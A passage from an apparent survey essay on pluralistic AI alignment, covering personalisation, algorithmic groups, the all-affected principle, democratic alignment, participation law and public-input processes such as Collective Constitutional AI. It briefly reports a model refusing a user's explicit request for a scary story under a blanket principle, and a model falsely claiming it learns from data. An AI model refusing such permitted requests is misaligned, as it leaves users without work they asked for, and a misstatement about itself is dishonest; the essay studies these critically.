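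Her stronger argument is that disadvantages add up. People with minority tastes in formality, detail and style get a model that is wrong for them in all three respects. Suppose 80% of a group take the majority view on each of five unrelated questions. Only about a third (0.8⁵) take it on all five, so a model that always follows the majority will be wrong at least once for the other two-thirds.

Gârbacea answers the objection that current models are good enough by saying that satisfied users have nothing better to compare them with. That is fair, but it doesn't show how much users would gain from personalisation. She cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, but that benchmark's tasks include writing headlines in a particular author's style, so the improvements are weak evidence about values. She also claims that personalisation helps users with minority preferences without making anyone else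 worse off. The result with five comparisons per user counts against this, since a poor guess about someone can be worse than treating her as average.

Much of her other evidence concerns neglected groups. She reports that the opinions models express are closest to those of liberal, educated Western people, and that a model asked what a wedding looks like will describe a Western one. This is a good reason not to train towards a single target for everybody. But developers could train towards a separate target for each group, so the case for individual targets has to be based on differences among members of the same group.

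### From the group to its members

In Wu and Bodhwani's example of two equal groups that choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a model that reverses the groups still gets the total right. They measure its error by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|.

The distance is zero for the whole population but ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6 for each group.

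Now suppose developers correct the model so that it describes both groups perfectly. If it gives everyone in the first group the majority answer, it still fails one member in five. A better estimate of the group can't help, because the estimate is already exact. Matching the group's proportions does worse, because a model that gives A to a random 80% of members and B to the rest suits only 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²).

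Dividing the group further may not help either, as these cases show.

| How the system treats the 80/20 group | Members it suits |
|---|---|
| Gives A to everyone | 80% |
| Gives A and B at random, in the group's proportions | 68% |
| Splits the group into halves that favour A by 90/10 and 70/30, then follows each majority | 80% |
| Separates a quarter of the group that favours B by 70/30, then follows each majority | 90% |

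The system learns something true about each half by splitting the group, but most people in both halves still prefer A, so nobody gets a different reply. Using a smaller group improves the answers only if its majority prefers a different answer from the larger group's majority. Asking people directly would work better than any of these. The replies would suit 94% of people, even with as many misleading answers as in the earlier example.

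A good estimate can also miss a small minority. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, a group splits 70/20/10 among three answers and a model predicts 70/30/0. The distance is only 0.1, but the model gives no weight to an answer that one person in ten chose.

### Boundaries, overlaps and spokespeople

The woman is a daughter, a carer, an employee and perhaps a member of a congregation. Carers as a group might favour a care home while her congregation favours keeping parents at home, and surveys of the two groups would not show which membership matters more to her. Wu and Bodhwani add that a role such as carer may reflect someone's current responsibilities more than a lasting preference. If one of her brothers took over the caring, she might immediately want different advice.

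The result can also depend on how a developer draws the group boundaries. In the two-group example, giving each group equal weight puts overall support for A at 50%. If the developer splits the first group into town and country, and both halves favour A by 80/20, weighting the three groups equally raises overall support to 60%, although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting groups by size avoids this, but then a small group has little influence. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the right weights depend on the aim, such as reproducing public opinion or protecting minorities.

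Developers could avoid some of these problems by consulting a group's representatives, but even a fairly elected spokesperson may not represent the members' views. Suppose five people choose between two candidates who disagree about care for parents, schooling and religious holidays. Three voters each agree with the first candidate on two subjects and disagree with him on the third, which is different for each voter. The other two agree with the second candidate on everything. The first candidate wins three to two, yet on every subject three of the five voters disagree with him. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox.

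People may also trust a spokesperson on some subjects but not others. The woman might be glad for a community leader to negotiate with a company about support for her language, without authorising him to speak for her about where old people should live.

### Classes that nobody knows they belong to

The members of a residents' association know that they belong to it and can resign. The association can meet, change its position and complain to a developer. Munch and Knudsen distinguish groups like this, which can act, from groups that only classify people. The distinction matters because many systems use categories that their members have never heard of. Helm's *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data* describes companies forming groups from large datasets without the members' knowledge.

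In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter (2022) calls the categories that AI systems create or use *algorithmic groups*. Some have ordinary names, such as dog owners, gamblers or single parents. Others are based on features with no obvious meaning to a person, such as patterns of mouse movement. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, even someone's choice of browser can put them in such a group, which companies may then use to decide on loans or job applications.

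Anti-discrimination law in Europe and North America seldom protects these groups unless they correspond to a protected one, such as a sex or an ethnic group. Wachter considers three ways of extending it:

- Courts could treat algorithmic groups as similar to protected ones, but most have no history of oppression and no recognised social identity.
- They could look for the moral wrong of discrimination, which the law understands as treating one group as worth less than another. A company that sorts people by how they scroll needn't think fast scrollers inferior.
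- They could appeal to the law's aim of levelling differences between groups, but it may be impossible to show that such a group is worse off than others.

She concludes that the law should protect algorithmic groups anyway, because their members can lose the same things as members of protected groups, including access to goods and services and control over their lives. She calls the problem *artificial immutability*. People can't change or avoid a feature they can't identify, so in practice it works like a trait they were born with. She traces this to five sources: opacity, vagueness, instability, involuntariness and invisibility (which she counts as one), and the lack of any social concept for the group.

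Most of these would apply if an assistant classed the woman as "family-minded" from a phrase she couldn't identify. An update could also move her to another class overnight. "Family-minded" is at least an ordinary idea, but if the class were only a region in a model's internal numbers, she couldn't look for other members to compare experiences with.

Mittelstadt (2017), in *From Individual to Group Privacy in Big Data Analytics*, argues that people whom an algorithm has grouped together share an interest in what information it creates about the group and what others do on the group's behalf. He would weigh this interest alongside individual privacy and the benefits of data analysis. *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy* likewise describes groups as a third party to consider alongside the individual and society. However, a right that belongs to the group is hard to use if no member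 knows the group exists, so a regulator or auditor would probably have to act for it.

These interests arise from the classification itself. Everyone classed as "family-minded" has an interest in companies not overcharging or misjudging them because of it, but they may disagree about care homes. Protecting the class would spare the woman some harms without helping an assistant decide what to tell her. Wachter's own remedy puts more weight on people's control over the criteria others use to judge them, which is closer to what the woman needs.

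A group can change from one kind to the other. If an app charged drivers more for owning a certain phone, they could organise and demand a change, but only after somebody told them about it.

### What studies of groups measure

Several studies from 2026 try to improve how models represent groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to ordinary training. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender, then trained seven models on ratings from different groups. Men had rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings produced answers that were more toxic by about 3.5 points out of 100. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants',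 raised emotional awareness by just under five points.

A group's feedback changes a model's average behaviour, but members of the same group often disagreed. For toxicity ratings, Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on conservatives' ratings therefore learns a compromise among people who disagree substantially.

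It isn't clear that these models serve the groups' interests either. Black participants rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, but the models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower on it than those trained on White participants' ratings. This may be because high ratings leave less for training to correct. It may also be because GPT-4o-mini did the final scoring, and its scores may not match what Black participants consider emotionally aware. To find out, Ali and colleagues would need members of each group to judge the model trained on their own group's ratings.

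The team also compared ways of handling disagreement, which made more difference than the choice of group.

| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information. But averaging the ratings, which merges dissenters with everyone else, works nearly as well as keeping every rating. Some of the benefit may come from recording how strongly people felt, which a majority vote discards. Each method still produces one model that treats all its users alike, so a dissenting rater influences the training without getting an answer that suits her.

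Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimate how opinion divides in a country without surveying anyone. Their system uses public statistics to build groups by age, sex and other relevant attributes, has a language model write several perspectives for each group, and averages the resulting answers. Across four models, its estimates were 8.4–26.4% closer to real survey results than those from an earlier method that gives each broad community a single view.

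Variation within groups mattered even for describing the groups. In a test with one of the models, writing several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the error by 32.9% for countries and 29.9% for the demographic subgroups that the team could check. The remaining error was larger for subgroups (0.267) than for countries (0.211), as one would expect if some errors cancel out in the country totals, though small survey samples could also contribute.

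In 56.8% of the country-question pairs in the same study, no answer had more than 60% support. In those cases, even a system that always gave the most popular answer would disagree with at least four people in ten. Wu and colleagues say that they estimate populations rather than predict individuals, and that their estimates shouldn't replace consultation with the communities concerned. The perspectives come from a language model that nobody chose to represent those communities.

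Collina, Goel and colleagues ask whether a market could serve different users even if no company shared their aims, in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026). In their mathematical model, companies commit to how their assistants will converse, and each user then picks the assistant that helps her most. The main condition is that some weighted sum of what the companies want from a user, with no negative weights, comes close to what she wants.

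If companies can treat each user separately, every user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant that knew only what all the companies know. If she did much worse, at least one company would gain by offering her something better, and it could do so without changing what anyone else gets. This no longer holds if every company must offer all its users the same assistant. A company that badly wants to keep one user uninformed may then tell nobody anything useful, and its competitors may do the same. Treating everyone alike can therefore harm even users who want the same thing.

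Collina and colleagues' theorems apply to individuals, but their experiment uses demographic groups as its "users". They took Americans' survey answers and defined a group's benefit from an answer as the share of its members who chose it. They found that combinations of language models approximated most groups' answers better than the best single model did. Among political groups, the very conservative were the hardest to match.

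Under that definition, whatever suits the group counts as suiting each member. In a group that favours A by 80/20, a woman who wants B would count as gaining 0.8 from A and only 0.2 from B, so a market that steered her towards A would look well aligned. The experiment supports the claim that a variety of models can serve different groups, but it doesn't test whether they can serve the different people within a group. The models also weren't competing for users.

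### When a group answer is enough

A group answer is good enough when nearly all the members would want it and a wrong answer would do little harm. If 80% of a group would want it, asking the individual is worthwhile once a wrong answer is about five times as bad as the interruption. If 98% agree, as Chinese respondents did about caring for ill parents, a wrong answer would have to be more than fifty times as bad, though moving a father out of his home could be worse than that.

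Serving group interests can also be enough when people have the same interests but different values. The woman and her neighbour disagree about duty, but both need to know what a care home costs and what help they can get at home. An assistant can give them the same information and let each of them decide how to weigh it.

Some goods, such as visiting hours, have to be shared, so people can only decide on them as a group. The decision should come from a group whose members know they belong to it and can challenge what others decide in its name. A class that an AI system has inferred doesn't meet this standard, even if membership in it accurately predicts what people want.

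In advice about someone's own life, a group answer is acceptable as a starting point if the assistant says that it is a starting point and drops it when the person gives a reason to. Some people also want a group answer because they give real weight to what their community does. A woman who asks how families like hers usually manage has asked for one, and an assistant that gives it is responding to her as an individual, as long as it doesn't assume that she means to do what those families do.

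## Whether serving those significantly affected is an adequate substitute

The woman's father has the most to lose in the care-home decision, because he would have to leave his house or stay there and risk the stairs. Yet he may never use the assistant, which could respond perfectly to his daughter's values and still treat him badly. Developers might therefore aim to serve everyone the assistant's answers significantly affect, whether or not they use it. This aim is based on the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it.

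### The principle and its difficulties

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in Emperor Justinian's code of law. Its modern form is usually credited to political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw problems with it. A city's decisions about schools and about zoning affect different people, so each might need its own electorate. People who pay more tax could claim more votes. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

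Another difficulty is that who is affected depends on what is decided. A brother who lives abroad has little at stake if the woman's family is choosing between two care homes in the same town, but a great deal if the father might move in with him. The family may consider that option only if somebody has already brought the brother into the discussion. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), responds by including everyone whom a decision might *possibly* affect. He accepts that everyone in the world should therefore have a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them.

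For an assistant with millions of users, that would include nearly everybody, and the principle would no longer single out the father. One remedy is to recognize claims only from people whom a decision affects *significantly*. Another is to give people influence in proportion to their stakes, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). Fung and Gray point out that some institutions already come close to this. A school's parent–teacher association, for example, is normally open only to its own parents and teachers.

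The choice of remedy can change the result. Suppose the father would lose 10 units of well-being by moving to a care home, while the woman would gain 4 and each of her two brothers would gain 2. Suppose they each vote for what suits them best.

| How the family shares out votes | For staying | For moving |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each person affected | 1 | 3 |
| One vote for each person with at least 3 at stake | 1 | 1 |
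| Votes in proportion to stakes | 10 | 8 |

If *s*ᵢ is what person *i* would gain from the move (negative for a loss), proportional voting favours moving exactly when Σ*s*ᵢ > 0. It picks whichever option is better for the family in total, so several small gains can outweigh one large loss. If the woman would otherwise have to give up her job, her gain might be 7 instead of 4, and the father would lose the vote by 11 to 10. It seems wrong that a man who can make his own decisions should have to leave his house because his children's gains slightly exceed his loss. His claim rests on the fact that it is his own life as well as on how much he has at stake.

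Two contributors to the volume that Fung and Gray introduce raise similar doubts. Joseph Carens argues that the most important questions about immigration are about what should be decided, not who takes part in the decisions. Anna Stilz argues that a say in a decision is weak protection for a minority because it may not have enough votes to defend its interests.

Somebody would also have to measure the stakes, and everyone in the family would have a reason to exaggerate theirs. Thomas Christiano, another contributor, points out that in a bargain the person with more at stake usually has less power, because their alternatives are worse. The father needs his daughter's help and can't easily walk away. If the assistant hears only from her, it may add to that imbalance.

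### Interests, a say and responsiveness

The assistant might owe the father three things. It could count his interests, such as his safety and his need for company, when it advises his daughter. It could help him have a say, perhaps by suggesting that she include him in the conversation. Or it could respond to his values, so that its advice changes if he cares more about his garden than about avoiding a fall.

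He could receive any one of these without the others. An assistant that knows only his age and medical history can count his interests without learning what he wants. He could have a say in a family vote and still lose, whatever his reasons. And if his daughter describes his values accurately, the assistant can respond to them even if he doesn't know about the conversation.

Laura Valentini, also writing in the volume, thinks decision-makers should consider affected interests almost everywhere, but that being affected doesn't by itself entitle someone to take part. The Brexit referendum affected her greatly, but she couldn't vote because she wasn't a citizen. She concludes that she was entitled to some influence because she contributed to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the country.

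Decision-makers who try to serve people without giving them a say can harm them. Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich discuss the Gates Foundation, which spent some $100 million on HIV/AIDS in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics blame the foundation for drawing health workers away from primary care with higher pay. Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that the foundation should give its beneficiaries influence even if its work does them no harm, because deciding on their behalf what is good for them fails to respect their autonomy. The same objection applies to an assistant that works out what is best for the father and never suggests asking him.

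The woman gives most weight to her father's wishes, so an assistant that serves her values will usually serve him too. Her neighbour's case is harder because he believes that a child's duty settles the matter. Suppose his mother would rather live in a care home than depend on him. An assistant that helped him keep her at home could pass all three checks, because its advice would follow his values whatever region he came from, but it would still wrong his mother by helping him overrule her.

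The assistant can avoid this and still respond to him. His values should decide how much of his own time and money he offers, but they don't give him authority over where his mother lives. The assistant can help him think about his duty, ask what his mother has said, and tell him that the choice is mainly hers. It could also reasonably apply the same-class check to her. If two sons with the same values wrote about mothers who wanted different things, they should get different advice.

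The main obstacle is that all the assistant's information about the mother comes from her son. He may misreport her wishes, or she may have told him what she thinks he wants to hear. If the assistant relies instead on what women her age usually want, it stereotypes someone who isn't there to correct it. Asking him more about her would help, but it would also give the company more information about someone who never agreed to provide any.

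### Who counts as a stakeholder

Designers often call the people who matter to a project its *stakeholders*. In value-sensitive design, a method for considering human values early in a technology's development, a stakeholder is anyone who interacts with the system or is affected by it. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, test this definition on a system that predicts whether a convicted defendant will reoffend. They also assume that designers should value every stakeholder's perspective and nobody else's.

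Their first problem case is the owner of a for-profit prison. If the system overestimates the risk of reoffending, courts may send more people to prison and he will earn more. The definition makes him a stakeholder, although most people would object to designers valuing his perspective. Their second case is a "divine alien legislator", whom the people of Earth have elected but who lives light years away and is unaffected by anything on Earth. The definition excludes the legislator, who nevertheless has legitimate authority over how courts use the system.

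Being significantly affected by a decision isn't enough to give someone a say in it, nor is it always necessary. In the care-home decision, a brother who expects to inherit the father's house could lose a great deal if it were sold to pay for the care, but that doesn't entitle him to decide. A court-appointed guardian could have authority over the decision and nothing personal at stake.

Ajmani and colleagues propose counting only *legitimate* stakeholders, to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. They say this excludes the prison owner and includes the legislator. But they assume that the system owes the prison owner nothing beyond what it owes everyone, which is the point in dispute. The legislator has authority because they were elected, but it is less clear why the system would owe the legislator anything. Their other proposal draws on critical race theory to prioritise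 marginalised people, so a defendant from a racial minority would come before the prison owner. This makes the designers' reasons explicit, though it wouldn't help an assistant choose between a father and his daughter.

One problem is that the original definition uses a single test to decide whom to consult, whom to protect, and whose decisions to accept. Designers could consult judges because they will use the system, protect defendants because it can lead to their imprisonment, and accept a legislature's decision because voters elected its members. None of these reasons requires designers to give the prison owner a say.

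### Aligned with whom

Economists call someone who delegates a task the *principal* and whoever carries it out the *agent*. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies this framework to AI. He argues that a system is aligned only relative to some principal, and only to some degree. He calls those who create, deploy, use or profit from a system *shareholders*, and those it affects *stakeholders*. The two groups overlap, but he expects the most serious misalignment where they don't. He counts users as shareholders, so the woman belongs in the same category as the company that built her assistant, while her father is only a stakeholder.

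LaCroix identifies three sources of misalignment. A system's objective may be a poor stand-in for the real goal, people may be unable to tell what the system is doing, or the system may serve one group of principals at another's expense. Predictive policing can involve all three. Police want to know where crime will happen, but the system learns from arrest records, which mostly show where officers have already been. It then sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods, whose residents are the least able to get it corrected.

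The father is in a similar position, because he can't see what his daughter has told the assistant or how it replied. Better information about her values would align the assistant more closely with her but might not help him.

LaCroix also argues that the more people a system has to serve, the fewer specific values they will all share, until only abstractions such as justice and welfare are left. This is a problem for any attempt to serve everyone affected with a single set of values. He concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance, in which institutions have to keep negotiating between competing groups. This conclusion is persuasive for a policing system, but less so for a conversation about one man's care, where only a few people have much at stake and the woman can ask them.

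### Letting those affected decide

Some writers want the people whom AI affects to decide how it should behave in general. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) argues that every affected individual and community is entitled to help shape and govern AI. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the case for preferring such democratic approaches to epistocratic ones, which rely on moral experts or theories.

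Reasonable people disagree about moral questions, and philosophers disagree about whether those questions have a single right answer, so developers can't show that the norms they give an AI system are objectively correct. Steingrüber and Baum call this a justificatory gap. Supporters of democratic approaches hope to fill it with a political justification, by giving everyone affected a say.

Schuster and Kilov (2025) object that current proposals for democratic alignment aren't democratic. They consider three: collecting moral judgments from crowds, training on human feedback, and *constitutional AI*, which trains a model to follow written principles. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting norms into a system, and that either experts or the public could choose the norms. That is a fair defence of the techniques, but using them doesn't make a project democratic. OpenAI's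 team, for example, chose the contractors whose judgments trained InstructGPT. The objection therefore still applies to any developer who presents feedback from hired raters as public consent.

One argument for a democratic approach is that people know what is good for them, so it gives better results. Another relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each has a 40% chance. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters are rarely independent and may not be competent enough, and that a panel of experts could use the same theorem. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with the doubts that motivated the democratic approach. Even if these objections fail, a vote on how much an old man's wishes should count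 in general wouldn't reveal what this particular man wants.

The other main argument concerns coercion. If an assistant refuses to order meat because of norms its user rejects, the people who chose those norms may be limiting her freedom. For this to favour a democratic approach, Steingrüber and Baum say its supporters must defend four claims:

1. Developers can coerce users through an AI system's norms.
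2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. An approach based on experts couldn't prevent it.

They find problems with every claim. A user who can easily buy the meat herself or switch to another assistant isn't being coerced, so keeping a variety of systems available might solve the problem without a vote. A democratic process also needs rules, such as equal votes, which some people may reasonably reject. A result that everyone has to agree on may be too vague to guide a system.

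Experts may also have a way to justify their choices under uncertainty. Steingrüber and Baum describe a rule called *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which scores each option under several moral views and weights the scores by how likely each view is to be right. Suppose developers give a 60% chance to the view that duty comes first and 40% to the view that the father should decide. Advice to keep him at home scores 10 on the first view and −20 on the second, while advice to ask him scores 4 and 10. The expected scores are −2 and 6.4, so the assistant should advise the woman to ask him, even though the developers think duty is more likely to come first. But somebody has to choose these numbers, and people who disagree about care homes would probably disagree about the numbers too.

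The coercion argument also concerns users, so it doesn't easily extend to the father. His daughter can change assistants if she dislikes the advice, but he can't opt out of the advice she receives. A competitive market might give every user a suitable assistant and still leave people like him unprotected.

Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public participation and adding safeguards against any one system becoming unavoidable. Some philosophers look instead for a procedure that everyone can accept as fair despite their disagreements. LaCroix replies that a fair procedure can settle who has authority, but the system may still pursue a poor proxy for what people agreed to, and they may be unable to tell.

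### What the law requires

Legislators have begun writing AI rules that provide for the participation of affected people. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) surveys these rules in Europe and the United States. Some of the main ones are listed below.

| Provision | What it offers affected people | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | Organisations assessing high-risk uses of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives | Official guidelines suggest that a survey could be enough |
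| EU AI Act, Article 27 and Recital 96 | Certain organisations using high-risk AI must assess its effects on fundamental rights, and could involve affected groups | Involving them is optional |
| EU AI Act, Article 67 | An advisory forum includes civil society | The Commission appoints members with recognised expertise in AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 95 | Codes of conduct can promote stakeholders' participation in design | The codes are voluntary |
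| Council of Europe convention on AI, Article 16 | Risk management considers the views of people whose rights may be affected | It applies only "where appropriate" |
| Colorado and Washington laws on facial recognition | State agencies must hold at least three community meetings and consider the issues raised | They cover only government use of facial recognition |

Most of these give people a chance to speak but no power to decide. Kaminski and Malgieri describe participation as largely optional and note that stakeholders can't veto a technology. An early draft of California's privacy rules would have made some businesses explain why they hadn't consulted outsiders, but the November 2024 proposal said only that a risk assessment "may" involve them. The EU has also delayed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 through an amending law, according to the National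 Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" (1969) helps show how little influence this is. It runs from manipulation at the bottom, through informing and consultation, to partnership and citizen control. *Position: The Right to AI* warns that participation without real decision-making power can become "participation-washing". Most of the legal duties in the table require consultation at most. Consultation can still be useful because it may reveal harms that a company has missed, but the company remains free to ignore what it hears.

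Kaminski and Malgieri attribute the weakness partly to an odd alliance between campaigners who want communities to govern the technology that affects them and supporters of light regulation who want companies to manage their own risks. Both can support consultation, but only the campaigners want communities to be able to refuse. The laws also rarely define what it means to represent a group, which leaves officials or companies to choose who speaks for it.

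The father would gain little from the GDPR or the AI Act. The GDPR protects people whose data a company processes even if they aren't its customers, so a company might have to seek the views of people like him, but that wouldn't give him influence over his daughter's conversation with the assistant. Article 22 lets people contest certain automated decisions that significantly affect them, but the assistant only advises and his daughter decides. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and some work by public authorities, so it might cover a council that used AI to allocate care-home places, but probably not an assistant that advises his daughter at home.

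Kaminski and Malgieri would give affected people rights, including a group right to contest AI systems once they are in use. Their proposal would help most when the same fault harms many people. If an assistant regularly advised families to overrule elderly parents, an organisation for older people could challenge that advice on behalf of parents who never saw it.

### Two different questions

The all-affected principle concerns who should influence a decision, so even a fair application of it can't replace individual responsiveness, which concerns whether a system takes account of what a particular person values. Suppose everyone with a significant stake in advice about elderly care took part in a fair process and agreed that assistants should always discuss the carer's health first. The rule would have a good claim to legitimacy, but an assistant that merely followed it could give the woman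 and her neighbour the same advice and would have no more information about what either parent wanted.

Unlike responsiveness to users, the principle still gives the father a claim on an assistant he doesn't use. It can also support individual responsiveness, because when a decision affects hardly anyone but the user, proportional influence gives her nearly all the say, and the assistant has good reason to follow her values. Jennifer Rubenstein, in the volume that Fung and Gray introduce, explores the principle's inverse, that people whom a decision doesn't affect shouldn't influence it. On that view, neither a company's contractors nor a national majority should decide where an old man lives.

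People in a fair process might also choose a rule that requires assistants to respond to individuals. None of them could be sure that they would share the majority's values on every question, or that they would always be the user rather than the parent. A rule that assistants should ask what the people most affected want, and adjust their advice to the answer, would protect them in either position.

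## Case reports of public participation in alignment

Several organisations have asked members of the public how an AI system should behave and published how they used the replies. Most wanted rules that everyone could share, so they didn't ask how far an assistant should adapt to each user. Four of these processes have documented methods and outcomes.

| Process | Who took part | What they could influence | How organisers combined their views |
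|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Written principles for an experimental model | Kept statements that both of two opinion groups supported |
| Habermas Machine, 2024 | 5,734 people in Britain | A statement of their own group's view | Held a simulated election between drafts, then revised the winner |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Proposals for changing OpenAI's rules for its models | Looked for shared preferences, then decided internally |
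| CoVal, 2026 | The same people, plus 297 new ones in a follow-up | Criteria for scoring answers | Averaged people's ratings of each criterion |

Participants in the four cases did not get assistants that followed their individual values. They could affect the answers they later got only by changing the answers everyone got.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI replaces some human rankings with a language model's judgments about which of two answers better fits a written principle. Anthropic, which developed the method, wrote the principles for its Claude models itself. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, asked the public to write some. CIP's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that written principles let people understand a system's rules and contribute to them.

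*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how organisers asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave. The sample matched American adults by age, gender, income and region, but left out anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements, and the organisers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training couldn't meet, such as one that the AI should report crimes.

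Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. Each statement *s* received a score for *group-aware consensus*:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

The formula ignores group size, so the larger group can't simply outvote the smaller one. Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723.

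Suppose the woman with the care-home question had taken part and proposed that an AI should put the wishes of the person who needs care first. If 95% of one group and 75% of the other agreed, her statement would score about 0.71 and fail, because the threshold is 0.723. A statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74 and pass, even though 14% of each group did not support it. The method therefore protects dissenters only if they vote alike on enough other subjects to form a group of their own. With two groups, a statement needs about 85% support in each to pass, but with five it would need about 94%.

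The organisers also dropped two opposing statements because neither had enough support across the groups. One put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Participants mostly agreed that a chatbot should be honest, respectful and impartial, and the organisers kept those principles. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model, and the woman and her neighbour disagree about a trade-off.

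One principle that survived favours the response that "most respects human autonomy", but does not specify whether this means the woman's autonomy or her father's. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who settle the meaning of a general rule by applying it case by case. On that comparison, the model settled what the public's rule meant in the woman's case.

### What the public's principles changed

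Huang and colleagues trained one model on the 75 principles that came out of this process and another on Anthropic's 58, keeping everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Raters found them about equally helpful but judged the model trained on Anthropic's principles slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

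The public's version scored lower for bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out the relevant facts. This is a benefit, though the test measures assumptions about people described in a question, not about the user. On a survey of political opinions, the public version's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans of every political leaning. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its more frequent refusals to give an opinion, which probably result from the principles about impartiality. A model can therefore give unrepresentative answers even when it follows rules written by a representative sample.

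It is harder to say how closely the model followed the public's principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle in its constitution. The published examples are mixed. When asked whether it agreed with a principle against giving information without high confidence in it, the public's model agreed but warned that withholding uncertain information could limit transparency. When asked whether it could learn new things, it claimed to become smarter with the data it was exposed to. That answer fits a principle about learning from mistakes but not several principles about truthfulness.

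In another example, a user asked for "a very scary story about death". The model trained on Anthropic's principles wrote one, but the model trained on the public's principles refused. Huang and colleagues link the refusal to a principle that favours the least scary response. Most participants presumably didn't want a chatbot to frighten people who hadn't asked for it, but the principle applied to every conversation, so it also overrode this user's explicit request.

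The two constitutions also differ on inferences about users. Anthropic's includes a principle that the model should make as few assumptions about the user as possible beyond what the conversation supports. The public's has no such principle, but it favours asking for clarification when the model is unsure what the user needs. An assistant that followed either one well might ask the woman about her father before advising her. Shared rules can therefore require responsiveness to individuals, if their writers think to include it.

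### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is a system for helping a group find a position that its members can share. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
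2. A language model drafts several possible group statements from those opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election between them picks a winner.
4. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised one.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views tended to be closer together after the discussion. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative British sample.

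Dissenters did better here than in the American process because they could object to a draft and see a new one. Tessler and colleagues analysed the wording and found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. But a statement may win wide agreement partly by being vague about what divides people. Human mediators also still won 44% of the comparisons.

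The third step is unusual among these cases because it models each participant separately. A developer could use the same kind of model to write a different statement for each person, but the Habermas Machine uses it to find one statement for all of them. The discussions were about British public policy, and nobody trained an assistant on the results. Such a system might help the woman's family write a plan for her father that they could all accept, but it wouldn't make her own assistant any more likely to follow her values afterward.

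### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. Participants didn't read the Model Spec itself. They came from 19 countries, but about a third lived in the United States and all had to read English.

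OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This is weaker support for the Spec than it seems, because some of the agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges had probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. The average also doesn't show where people disagreed, which was mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

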